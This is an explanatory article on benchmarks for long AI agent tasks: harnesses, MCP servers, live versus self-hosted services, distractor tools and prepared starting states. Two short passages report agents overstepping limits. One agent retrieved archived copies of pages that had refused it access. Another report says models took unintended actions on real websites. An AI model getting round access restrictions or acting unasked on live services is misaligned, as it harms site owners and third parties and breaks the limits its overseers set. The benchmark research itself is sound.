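# Benchmarks for long AI agent tasks across real applications and services

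## What these benchmarks test and how a task is built

A benchmark for long agent tasks is a fixed set of jobs that an AI system must carry out in working applications, such as an email inbox, an online shop's database or a team wiki. The system receives a request in ordinary language and works in the applications on its own. After it stops, a checker, usually a script, inspects the data in the applications to determine whether the run succeeded. The main result is the success rate, the share of runs that pass.

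That rate depends on both the model and what the benchmark's builders supply: the connection to the applications, the data in them, the wording of the request, and the checker. Interpreting it therefore requires some knowledge of how a task is built.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot open an inbox. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it signals that the job is finished or reaches a step limit. Software called the harness makes this possible by giving the model a list of tools, carrying out the actions it chooses, returning the results and managing the context (the text the model can take in at one time).

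Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a simple harness for their benchmark, *The Tool Decathlon* (Toolathlon). When a tool returns an error, the harness passes the error message to the model instead of ending the run. It cuts tool outputs at 100,000 characters and stores the full text where the model can page through it. If the context still overflows, the harness clears everything except the original request and a preview of the last ten turns. These features are separate from the model, but any of them could determine whether a run succeeds. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent evaluation as a test of the harness and the model working together.

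The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function. Each call gives the function's name and its inputs, for example to read an email or add a row to a table. Some benchmarks give the agent a screen instead, so it acts through clicks and keystrokes and receives screenshots as results.

Developers used to write a custom connector for each application they wanted a model to use. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a common standard, MCP. A small program called an MCP server makes an application's functions available to any harness that follows the standard. As Willison explains in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the server presents a list of its tools, and the model can then call them. Anthropic's documentation page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares the standard to a USB-C port, which works with many devices.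 According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, and Claude's own directory listed over 950 servers. This gave benchmark builders many ready-made connections to real software. MCP covers only the connection, so the application behind the server can be either a live service that its owner runs or a self-hosted service that the benchmark runs and can reset.

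### How this differs from older tests

Most early tests of language models had a prompt, a response and a rule for marking the response. Tests of function calling checked whether the model had picked the right function and filled in its inputs correctly. Neither kind shows whether the work got done. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the ThinkingBox benchmark of business workflows, lists ways an agent can fail while making valid calls. It can call the right function on the wrong customer's record, update the record before getting a confirmation that company policy requires, or send the customer an acceptable message without changing anything. It can also do the job and then make a further change that the policy forbids.

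So these benchmarks check the applications themselves. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Long tasks are also harder because the agent changes things as it goes and builds on its earlier results. If it copies the wrong order number at the third step, every later step that uses that number will be wrong too, even if the agent carries it out competently.

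### The five parts of a task

Li and colleagues define a ThinkingBox task as a bundle of five things,

$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C}),$$

and the same description fits most other benchmarks of this type, with a part missing here and there.

- $b_0$ is the starting state. The environment state is everything the applications hold at a given moment, including messages, records, files and settings; the starting state is what they hold when the agent receives the request.
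- $g$ is the user's goal. ThinkingBox splits it into an opening request, which the agent gets at once, and further facts that the agent gets only by asking.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools the agent may call.
- $\mathcal{U}$ is the simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions in place of a person. Many benchmarks have none.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of hidden checks on the result. In ThinkingBox a run passes only if every check holds, a rule known as binary completion.

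During a run, the agent can message the user, call a tool or stop. Some tool calls only read the environment's state, while others change it. A lasting change made this way is called a side effect, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The agent never sees the whole state of the environment. A tool returns only what the agent requested: an inbox search gives the matching messages, a database query gives the matching rows, and a screenshot shows the windows on top. The simulated user reveals its extra facts only when asked, and the agent never sees the checks. The agent has to work from the history of the run, which consists of the request and every message and tool result so far. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop computer use, describes its tasks in the same way. Both papers call this set-up a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step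 action in which the actor's observations reveal only part of the underlying state.

This makes gathering information a large part of the agent's work. Two very different states can look identical until the agent makes the call that distinguishes them. The agent may also not notice that it wrote to the wrong place unless it reads the record back.

### A worked example: grading homework

In one Toolathlon task, the agent acts as a teaching assistant. It is asked to search the email inbox for submissions of the second homework, download the attached Python files, run each one, and enter a grade in Canvas, a system for managing university courses. A correct file gets 10 and any other file gets 0. If a student submitted more than once, the latest file counts.

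The relevant parts of the starting state are an inbox with the submissions, a Canvas course with its students, and a folder on the agent's machine. Li and colleagues run both the mail server and Canvas in isolated containers. With the real online services, they would have had to register an account for every student and restore every inbox and gradebook before each run. The folder contains the assignment text and a table of the students' Canvas ID numbers, and the request includes the location of both.

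The rule about the latest file makes this task harder than a simple loop over students. Before trusting any test result, the agent has to work out which messages come from the same student and which of them arrived last. An agent that grades each attachment as it finds it may enter a 0 for a broken first draft and never notice the corrected file further up the inbox. Because the agent has only a partial view of the inbox, it can't tell whether there is a resubmission until it looks for one. The task also requires a little judgement. The instructions include running the files and checking for errors, and they mention the assignment's requirements, but they don't specify how to grade a file that runs without errors and solves the wrong problem. The sensible reading is that such a file is incorrect.

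The agent needs access to email, Canvas, a terminal and the file system. Toolathlon gives each task only the MCP servers that are useful for it, always fewer than ten, but loads every tool those servers offer. The agent therefore has about 70 tools per task on average, many of them irrelevant to the task.

There is no simulated user. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the request, tells the agent to work independently because the user will provide nothing further. The harness also treats any reply without a tool call as a sign that the agent has finished. If an agent grading assignments stops to ask whether late submissions count, the run ends with the grading incomplete.

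The hidden checks are in a script written for this one task, which compares the outcome, here the grades in Canvas, with the expected one. If the agent gives one student the wrong grade because it graded an older file, the run fails, even if every tool call was valid and all the other grades are right. A test of single function calls would not catch this mistake.

### What "long-horizon" means

Researchers call tasks like this one long-horizon, a term whose meaning has changed a good deal. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used it for a set of 812 web tasks. They asked task writers for tasks that took more than one or two actions, such as posting a greeting on a forum. A year later, Xie and colleagues stopped their OSWorld runs after 15 steps. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns on average, with a limit of 100, where a turn is one round of the model responding and the harness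 running its calls. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), one Claude model at its highest reasoning setting averaged 318 tool calls per task.

Calls or turns are easy to count, but the number depends on the agent as much as on the task. On the same 108 Toolathlon tasks, the average ranged from 8.3 turns for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 28.5 for Qwen 3 Coder. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents ran online shops through a simulated year, which Claude Opus 4.7 completed in 432 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2,628. A low number can mean that an agent was efficient or that it gave up early. The number also depends on how much a single action can do, since an agent that can write code may process fifty files with one call.

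Human working time avoids this problem because it does not depend on which agent takes the test. The median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. That is a 48-fold increase, while tool calls increased only about tenfold, from around 30. Human time also does not reliably predict what agents find difficult, because tasks that people found easy often remained hard for the agents.

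A third meaning concerns how much the steps depend on one another. *OSWorld 2.0* required each task's difficulty to come from interdependent steps, not from repetition or strings of unrelated subtasks. Fan and colleagues likewise hold that long-horizon work is more than a chain of short tasks. In the homework example, doubling the class size would roughly double the human hours, and perhaps the tool calls, without making any student's grade depend on another's. The steps depend on one another within each student's case, as the agent goes from the message to the right file, then to the test result, and then to the right line of the gradebook. This seems the most useful of the three meanings because it captures how early mistakes spoil later work, but it is also the hardest to measure.

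Fan and colleagues also distinguish episodic tasks from continuing ones, using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. Episodic tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. Continuing tasks have no natural end, so they are scored on what has accumulated by a cut-off date, such as the money in the shop's account. Toolathlon, *OSWorld 2.0* and ThinkingBox are episodic.

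### From WebArena to hour-long workflows

Before WebArena, many tests compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence, which penalised other valid routes to the same result. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues instead built working versions of four kinds of website (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting platform and a content management system) and checked whether the agent had achieved the goal. In 2024, Xie and colleagues extended this approach to the whole desktop, with 369 tasks in virtual machines. Each task has its own checking script and its own starting state, often meant to resemble work in progress, with files and programs already open. Other benchmarks that year replaced the screen with functions that the agent calls directly. AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. *ProST* (2025), a study of small language models that uses AppWorld, reports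 that it has 457 functions and a database of 370,000 rows describing about 100 users. AppWorld's checks also detect unwanted changes elsewhere in the data. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a simulated user. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the agent handles a customer's request in conversation and calls tools while following a written company policy. TheAgentCompany, from the end of 2024, gave agents an employee's tasks in a simulated software firm.

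MCP appeared in November 2024, and many benchmarks built on it followed in 2025. Li and colleagues, who built Toolathlon, compare it with nine of them, including MCPMark, MCPUniverse and LiveMCPBench. They say that most of the nine confined each task to a single application, started from empty or artificial data, or used a language model to judge results. This is a competitor's assessment, but it shows what they wanted Toolathlon to do differently. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. Most of the tasks require several applications, and a script checks every result.

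Benchmarks in 2026 moved towards whole pieces of office work. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 workflows and 31 self-hosted websites, including a bank and a team chat. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. ThinkingBox covers 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and support desks at a bank and a consulting firm, and runs each task 20 times per model to measure how often a success repeats. In November, *OS-Omni* (2026) extended long workflows beyond a single computer, with tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its applications keep their accounts, shopping carts and calendars from one step to the next.

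## Connecting agents to real applications

An agent processing a refund needs a shop system that holds the customer's order. Benchmark builders can connect the agent to a live service, install working shop software as a self-hosted service, or write a simulated service, which is a program that imitates some of a shop's functions using a table of invented orders.

| | Live service | Self-hosted service | Simulated service |
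|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reaches | The owner's product, over the internet | Working software on the benchmark's machines | Functions that imitate an application |
| Who controls the data | The owner and the account holders | The benchmark | The benchmark |
| Reset between runs | Scripts delete and restore records, as far as the service allows | Scripts restart the software and refill it | The program reloads its data |
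| Usual trouble | Logins, rate limits, CAPTCHAs, changed pages | Installation work, differences from the product it replaces | Missing features, unrealistically smooth behaviour |

These approaches overlap. A website built from scratch to resemble a bank's is both self-hosted software and an imitation. Benchmarks also combine the approaches. In one Toolathlon task, the agent looks up open positions in Notion, a live team wiki, and sends rejection emails through a self-hosted mail server.

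### Live services

Of Toolathlon's 32 MCP servers, 20 connect to remote resources, 11 work on local ones, and the terminal server does both. The remote applications include Google Sheets, Notion, GitHub and Snowflake, a cloud database for company data. Nobody has to build these applications for the benchmark, and the agent uses the same products as paying customers and gets the same error messages.

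Thirteen of the 20 remote servers can only read data, such as research papers, maps, share prices or train times, so they need no reset between runs. The other seven can create, change or delete records. If one run adds a row to a Notion database, the next run will find it there unless a script removes it first. Li and colleagues wrote scripts that clear old records and add new ones, but these scripts can do only what Notion allows an account holder to do. Each task also runs in its own container, which keeps local files separate but can't isolate data on Notion's machines if two runs share a workspace.

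Toolathlon's official software image does not include all the services, accounts and credentials that an evaluation requires, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. A team that hosts its own evaluation must register accounts, obtain access tokens and start the local applications before running the first task. Different teams will therefore use different accounts, perhaps with different usage limits.

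*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) treats such problems as part of the test. It has 1,000 tasks on 36 MCP servers, and the services behind them impose real rate limits (caps on how many calls an account may make in a given time) and return results split over several pages, mismatched data formats and temporary errors. A competent agent should cope with these, for example by waiting and trying again, and Toolathlon supplies a tool called sleep for this purpose. But a run can also hit a rate limit because many other runs are using the same account, and then the failure has little to do with the agent.

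Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each MCP server and restart it between evaluations to keep conditions steady. This controls the connector and, for a local file system, can also control the data. Weather and web-search services still change even when the connector stays the same, and Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect this drift.

*LiveMCPBench* (2025) avoided the account problem by leaving out servers that require access keys. It started with 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace. After removing the servers that required keys and checking that the rest worked on their own, it had 70 servers with 527 tools. Anyone can run these without registering anywhere, which makes the results much easier to reproduce. But access keys protect private and changeable data, so the filter tends to exclude the inboxes, company databases and team wikis where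 much office work takes place.

### Benchmarks on the live web

An agent can also use live services through their websites, as a member of the public would. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, April 2026) contains 200 such tasks, many of them drawn from the browsing histories of volunteers in the United States and Britain. Each task requires the agent to use several sites, for instance to compare products or plan a trip. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 44.5% of the tasks, but only 11.0% of the 109 classed as hard.

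The volunteers supplied 2,380 labelled browsing sessions, of which 696 passed checks on feasibility, login requirements, label accuracy and overall quality. Because the tasks run on the live web, Jang and colleagues also limited them to reading and other low-impact actions. An agent may put an item in a shopping cart, but the tasks avoid purchases and form submissions. The benchmark therefore covers research and comparison well but omits much of what people do afterwards.

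Some websites still refused access. When a page returned a 403 (access denied) error, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes retrieved an old copy from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. In one run it recovered a class schedule this way. This was resourceful, but the schedule could be out of date, and Jang and colleagues list the behaviour among possible ways around access restrictions. A benchmark on self-hosted sites would have revealed it only if the designers had included both a refusal and an archive.

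An answer written in advance can become wrong when a website changes. *Odysseys* instead gives each task a list of requirements, and a language model judges from the agent's actions and screenshots whether the agent met them. This evidence is recorded during the run, so a later price change does not alter it.

*Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) handles change differently. It has 77 tasks, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75 or a studio flat to rent. Before any agent runs, curators set an average of 7.6 success criteria per task, without naming a correct bag or flat. The agent must cite web pages for its claims, and the evaluation fetches those pages again when judging the result. If a page won't load, the claim counts as unverified rather than false.

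Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best strict pass rate, 54.55% (42 of the 77 tasks). A strict pass requires an overall score of at least 85%, with no part of the result below 3 on a five-point scale. Huang and colleagues repeated any attempt interrupted by an execution failure or a timeout until they had one clean run per task. This keeps network faults out of the score. It also gives agents that were too slow another chance, although the limit of 3,000 seconds per turn was generous.

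When a judge fetches live pages to check an agent's output, the score depends on when the judging happens. Huang and colleagues scored one fixed set of agent outputs three times. The average fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, review counts and available dates on the pages had changed. When they instead ran three agents again after 30 days and judged the new outputs promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the comparisons between agents came out in the same order. A live benchmark can therefore still compare agents fairly if each output is judged soon after the run.

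Live access can also affect people uninvolved in the test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Researchers usually can't restore other people's databases after a bad run, as they can with a benchmark's own database.

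### Self-hosted services

As the homework-grading task showed, live services are difficult to use because someone has to register every account and restore its contents before each run. Every team running Toolathlon would have needed hundreds of Google accounts to create a realistic Gmail inbox. Li and colleagues therefore replaced Gmail with Poste.io, an open-source mail server that runs on the tester's own machine, where a script can create and fill dozens of accounts. They replaced Shopify with WooCommerce, an open-source shop program, for the same reason.

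Self-hosting also makes the tasks run faster. With ten tasks running in parallel on one 16-processor machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through all 108 in about 70 minutes.

The loss of realism depends on the application. Toolathlon can run the actual Canvas and Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, because both are open source. For email, it uses Poste.io as a substitute for services like Gmail. Sending, searching and reading email are much the same everywhere, so a good result with Poste.io is decent evidence that an agent can handle them. It is weaker evidence about Gmail, which has its own search syntax, labels and spam filter.

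Banks and visa offices do not publish their software, so benchmarks that include such services have to use imitations. *OSWorld 2.0* has 31 self-hosted websites, including portals for insurance claims, visa applications and conference management. Agents use them through a browser on a full desktop that also has ordinary programs such as LibreOffice. In one task, the agent files an expense claim in an old-fashioned reimbursement portal. It has to follow a tutorial, take the right amount from messy receipts, and trace the order through imitations of Gmail and a Chase bank account.

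The team used its own sites because live sites change their layouts and block automated visitors, and because nobody can recreate the account histories that a task depends on. On its own sites, the team can also give the account any history and send the agent new messages during a run, which no bank would permit.

An imitation of a real portal has only the pages and rules that its builders wrote, and it may contain shortcuts that the real one would not. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore looked for ways to earn credit through files, browser storage or programming interfaces without doing the work. Even after such an audit, an imitation can test whether an agent fills in a bank's forms correctly, but not whether a real bank's website would let the agent in.

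### Simulated services

A simulated service goes further and uses no real application. A tool called "cancel order" may be just a few lines of code that change one field in a table. Some benchmarks instead have a language model make up the tool's reply. Li and colleagues place τ-bench, ACEBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard at the simulated end of the range, and AppWorld, whose imitations are more detailed, closer to real software.

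Resetting is easy because the program only has to reload its data. There are no accounts to register, no rate limits and no outages, so runs are cheap and every agent gets the same conditions. Conditions are less consistent if a language model simulates the tool. Unless separate code keeps the records, an order the model invented at the third step may be missing by the thirtieth.

The main objection to simulated tools is that they fail only in the ways their programmers anticipated. Bandi and colleagues list this as a threat to a benchmark's validity, since agents in real use face rate limits, incomplete pages of results and unexpected formats. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint, and both groups were presenting benchmarks with real applications, but the objection applies to any claim about how an agent will perform in deployment. It matters less for narrower questions, such as whether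 an agent follows a refund policy. Testing that requires accurate orders and an accurate policy, and a randomly failing server would mostly add noise.

### Repairs, errors and long outputs

Toolathlon connects agents to real applications through 32 MCP servers. Li and colleagues found that many open-source servers available at the time had bugs or lacked tools that the benchmark's tasks required. They wrote four servers themselves, for email, Google Cloud, PDF files and WooCommerce, and revised 13 others by tidying up the outputs, improving error handling and adding missing tools.

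Without these repairs, a good agent could have failed because a server dropped half the records the agent requested. The repairs also gave Toolathlon's agents better connectors than a user would have got by downloading the same servers at the time. The scores therefore depend on both the model and the repaired servers, and may overstate what the model could do with the originals.

Some gaps remained, and the agent had to work around them. The server for Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, cannot change anything there, but one task requires the agent to add licence information to dataset pages. The request mentions a file containing an access token, which the agent could use in a short program to make the change. DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the correct licence but kept trying the server and web searches. In its 28th turn, it reported the licence in a message and stopped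 without changing the pages.

The harness determines what happens after a failed tool call. Toolathlon's harness is based on the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the SDK ends the run when a tool returns an error or the model calls a tool that does not exist, but Toolathlon's harness passes the error back to the model. In the Notion recruitment task, the default would have ended the run when Claude Sonnet 4 tried to delete a sample entry with a function meant for blocks of text and Notion rejected the call. Instead, the model tried the function for pages, which worked. Later it sent a new candidate's details in the wrong format, reread the structure of the database and sent them again correctly. It completed the task after 45 tool calls.

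Error rates alone are a poor guide to a model's ability. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation across models between how often tool calls failed and the overall success rate. Within most models, however, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and GPT-5 showed the largest gap. Both results would make sense if agents can learn how a tool works from error messages, but also make more errors when they misunderstand the tool or the task is hard. Calls to tools that don't exist are a clearer warning sign, and the leading models made few of them.

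Very long outputs cause a different problem. An agent that requests an entire database table or a web page's source can receive more text than the model can take in. Toolathlon's harness shortens such outputs and stores the full text for the agent to search, but most models still succeeded less often in runs that contained one. Such runs made up about 15% to 35% of the total, depending on the model. Li and colleagues note that the tasks were often logically simple, such as comparing prices. The choice of call is probably part of the problem, since an agent that filters its query first may never receive the long output.

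### Tools, screens and code

The interface changes what an agent has to do, even within the same application. To find a customer's latest order through an MCP server, the agent picks a function, gives the customer's number and receives the order as text. Through a screen, it has to find the search box, type, read the result from an image and perhaps scroll. This takes more steps, and each can fail for reasons unrelated to the order. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click, and *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately includes this difficulty.

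A list of tools helps the agent considerably by showing which operations exist and hiding the menus, pop-ups and half-relevant pages that a person would have to deal with. An agent that works through a screen can use any program, including the many that have no MCP server. A tool-based benchmark is therefore the better test of planning and handling data across applications, while a screen-based one is closer to operating a person's computer. Li and colleagues point out that agents could also attempt Toolathlon's tasks through a screen or a command line if testers gave them the necessary passwords and tokens. The resulting score would measure a different mix of skills.

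The distinction blurs when agents can write code. Toolathlon gives every agent a tool for running Python. In *Odysseys*, agents work through a screen, but their actions can take the form of Python commands. In eight runs, GPT-5.4 used a single action to paste a whole table into a spreadsheet instead of filling the cells one by one. In 23 runs, it opened the source code of a faulty product page and searched it for details such as stock status. These are legitimate ways to do the job, but they depend more on programming than on skill with a mouse.

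How a harness limits the length of a run can also affect scores. *Odysseys* stops a run after 100 calls to the model, and one call can contain several actions. Jang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call and once queued 24, while Claude Opus 4.6 always took one. Opus reached the limit on 39% of tasks but still scored 44.5%, against 33.5% for GPT-5.4. The gap would probably have been wider if the limit had counted actions instead of calls.

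### Irrelevant tools

Agents that use MCP servers also have to choose among tools, and most benchmarks provide more tools than a task requires. Toolathlon loads every tool on the relevant servers, which gives the agent 28 to 128 tools per task. Li and colleagues expect more unrelated tools to make a task harder because the agent has to pick out the relevant ones. The tool descriptions also take up space in the model's context before work begins.

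*MCP-Universe* (2025) tested how agents perform when they have access to unrelated tools. Its agents are normally given only the servers relevant to a task, but in a second condition they were given seven servers and 94 tools for every task. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map and navigation tasks fell from 22.22% to 11.11%. GPT-4.1's fell from 23.08% to 15.38% on browser tasks and from 40% to 35% on financial analysis.

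The drops, including the halved success rate, involve few tasks. The benchmark has 231 tasks in six domains, and the published percentages imply 45 navigation tasks, 39 browser tasks and 40 finance tasks. The three drops therefore amount to five, three and two tasks, respectively. Agents often get different results when they repeat the same task, so chance could account for some of the decline. However, all three success rates fell, which agrees with Payne's *Tool-space Interference* (Microsoft Research, summer 2025). It reported that giving an agent more tools can sometimes lower its performance.

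How much extra tools distract an agent depends on their similarity to the tools it needs, as well as their number. A tool for editing slides is unlikely to distract an agent that is looking for a share price, but a second tool for share prices might. Bandi and colleagues therefore gave MCP-Atlas distractors from categories similar to those of the necessary tools. Each task offers between 6 and 37 tools. The average is 15.2, of which about four are necessary and the other 11 are distractors. The request never names a server or a tool, so the agent has to work out from the task which ones to use. MCP-Atlas shows its agents far fewer tools than Toolathlon does, but the wrong ones are easier to mistake for the right ones. In *LiveMCPBench*, agents have the different problem of searching a large collection of 527 tools.

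Bandi and colleagues left a comparison without distractors to future work, so it is unknown how much the distractors lower MCP-Atlas scores, but their breakdown of failures gives a partial answer. They used an automated diagnosis to assign a main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failed attempts by 20 models. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 9.0% of these failures overall, 14.1% for Kimi K2.5, 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The newest models in the comparison seldom failed by choosing a plausible but wrong tool, though a long tool list could still reduce their performance in ways this count would miss, such as by crowding the context. Some older models had a more basic problem, such as o3 Pro, which called no tool at all in 40.1% of its failures.

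## Setting up the state of the applications

The same request can be a short or a long task depending on the starting state of the applications. Grading the second homework is a short job if the inbox holds three messages with one file each, but a much longer one if it holds several hundred messages, some students have submitted twice and two of them share a surname. Li and colleagues similarly note that working with the only file in a folder is easier than working with ten files, some useful and some unrelated, even if the instructions are almost identical.

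The more data an application contains, the more items the agent can miss. Similar items also make a task harder. When an old draft has nearly the same name as the final version, the agent has to work out which is which. Leftovers from earlier work can make a normally correct action wrong. For example, if a shopping cart already contains an item, an agent that adds the requested one and pays will buy both.

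Toolathlon's task-tracker task illustrates how a large state can make a task harder. The agent has to look through the recent work of more than ten developers, spread over separate branches of a software project, and add their new tasks to a Notion page. Claude Sonnet 4 began to follow a suitable procedure but did not open all the relevant files and folders, and it left the page with 91 rows instead of 116. The same procedure might have been good enough for a project with two developers. This is a single run on a single state, so it doesn't measure how much the size of the state matters.

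### Writing the data

In Toolathlon, 72 of the 108 tasks begin with a prepared starting state. A script fills the applications with data, a folder of files is placed on the agent's machine, or both. A graduate student in computer science needed four to six hours on average to implement a task, including its setup and checker, and each round of review took about five hours per task. At those rates, the whole benchmark took roughly 430 to 650 hours to implement, plus about 540 hours for each round of review.

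Benchmark builders first need data that look like a real person's work. For *OSWorld 2.0*, annotators collected or adapted real documents where they could, and wrote artificial records only when privacy, publication or control over the task required it.

Another option is to reconstruct a real user's workspace. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 200 tasks in *DuMateBench* from sessions on DuMate, an agent platform with millions of users. They chose one request from each session, set a cut-off just before it, and filled the task's workspace with the files that existed at that moment. If someone had later overwritten a file, they restored the last version from before the cut-off, and they dropped the task if they could not recover an essential file. They also left out everything from after the cut-off because it might have given away the answer. These workspaces keep the clutter of real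 folders, such as temporary notes, outdated versions and files with confusingly similar names.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, generated all their data instead. Language models wrote a large pool of user profiles, message histories, stock listings and other records in advance. A number called a seed then determines which of these records the benchmark's seven simulated applications hold at the start:

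$$s_0 = \text{Sample}(\mathcal{C};\ \mathrm{PRNG}(\sigma)).$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $\mathcal{C}$ is the pool of records and $\sigma$ is the seed. PRNG is a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same seed. Two teams that use the same seed therefore get the same contacts, carts and permissions. With another seed, a user may have different permissions or may not exist, so an agent can't rely on a memorised set-up. This makes it easy to vary the starting state, but how realistic the records are depends on the models that generated them.

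### Making the applications agree

A person's records refer to one another. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, draws on receipts, bank charges and an earlier report. If an annotator had mistakenly typed $214 on the receipt and $241 in the bank account, a careful agent would stop at the discrepancy, while a careless one might pass.

The team therefore built each task's files, accounts and messages around one coherent user profile, so that identifiers, dates, amounts, earlier submissions and message histories match. Some tasks contain stale or contradictory information that the designers deliberately included for the agent to sort out. They tagged 39 of the 108 tasks as involving such conflicts.

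The applications' dates also have to match. An email about a meeting "tomorrow" makes sense only if the mail server, the calendar and the agent's computer are set to the same date. ComplexMCP gives its applications one simulated clock for this reason.

Designers also plant obstacles that the request does not mention. One Toolathlon task asks the agent to find the best of ten saved versions of a model and publish it on Hugging Face with its test results. The workspace contains no results, so the agent has to run the tests itself. Li and colleagues also put some easily fixed syntax errors in the test code. Claude Sonnet 4 still identified the right version, but it failed the task because it did not upload the images that the model's description page needed.

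In all these benchmarks, the builders prepare a state to suit a task. For *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) built a company first. They rewrote historical data donated by a real company into the records of a fictional pharmaceutical firm, PharmaCo. Three settings determine what the agent can see and change: the version of the company's records, the date, and the employee whose job the agent takes over. The agent gets everything this employee could have opened on that date, most of which has nothing to do with the task. For two of the six jobs, that meant 775 files. Two industry experts then wrote eight tasks, each based on a real event at the company.

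Someone who collects files for a task already knows the answer and can easily leave out the distractions that a real employee would face. An existing company archive already contains those distractions. But this approach is expensive. The study, which had eight tasks and 192 scored runs, cost about $18,000, mostly for experts' time.

### Loading, checking and resetting

A script then loads the data into the applications. For the homework task, it has to create the students' mail accounts, deliver their messages in the right order and enrol the same students in the Canvas course. The order matters because only each student's latest file counts.

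Loading can fail partway through. If the mail server stopped accepting messages after 40 of 60 submissions, the agent would get a different task from the one designed, and the checker would still require 60 grades. The setup therefore needs its own check that everything loaded.

Hua and Lian record a checksum for every file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. Before a run, they check the rebuilt company and the employee's workspace against the recorded list. To test the method, they built PharmaCo and each of the six employees' workspaces three times, and all the copies matched. The checks also caught all four errors they planted: an altered file, a private file the employee should not see, a renamed file from the grader's side and a missing piece of evidence.

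Matching checksums show that the state is the one the builders made, but not that the task is solvable. Hua and Lian therefore asked two other specialists whether the employee's files contained enough evidence for each of the 72 grading criteria. The reviewers agreed on 66. Both found the evidence for one criterion insufficient, and the team filled that gap before the experiment.

Each run also needs its own copy of the state, so DuMateBench and Toolathlon give every run a separate container. The agent must not be able to reach the grading material, so Niu and colleagues run the agent without administrator rights and run the evaluation outside its container.

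The applications have to return to the starting state between runs. If the 91 rows from Claude's attempt at the task-tracker were still on the Notion page, the next agent could reach 116 rows by adding only 25. An agent that did all the work might create duplicates and fail. Clearing old data before a run, as Toolathlon's scripts do, is safer than relying on clean-up afterwards, because a crashed run may never reach its clean-up step.

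Without a record of the reset, a tester whose agent passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday can't tell whether the agent did worse or started from a different state. *COMEMBENCH* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, divides each run into preparation, execution, verification and clean-up. For tasks that change application data, it saves a digest of the state, which works like a checksum, and a receipt for the clean-up. It also counts infrastructure faults separately from agents' failures.

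### Experiments that vary only the state

Much of the evidence that realistic starting states make tasks harder comes from comparisons between benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, where the accounts have histories. The newer tasks are also far longer and use more applications, so the 63-point drop is weak evidence that the starting state matters. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 took 26.8 turns per task on Toolathlon and 7.5 on MCP-Universe, which has simpler starting states. That comparison has the same weakness, since most MCP-Universe tasks involve a single application.

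Two studies from 2026 kept the request fixed and changed the state. In the first, Hua and Lian gave three agents the eight PharmaCo tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent had everything the employee could see. In the other, as in most benchmarks, it had only the files or records that an expert had picked for the task (a median of nine). The task, grading criteria and ag
ent settings stayed the same.

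| | Materials picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read enough evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Pass rate when it had read enough evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Failures without having read enough evidence | 63 | 175 |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The pass rate fell by 8.7 percentage points with the full set of files (95% confidence interval: 1.0 to 15.6 points). The interval is wide because the study had only eight tasks from one company. Once the agents had read the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the main difficulty was finding it. This comparison is less certain because the agents found evidence for different criteria in the two conditions.

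The effect also varied by task. With the experts' selection, the share of criteria that agents passed rose by 27.1 percentage points in an audit of a supplier change. It fell by 13.0 points in a task about defending a validation study, although agents found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the smaller starting state made this task harder because the experts had left out related records that agents needed to make sense of the evidence.

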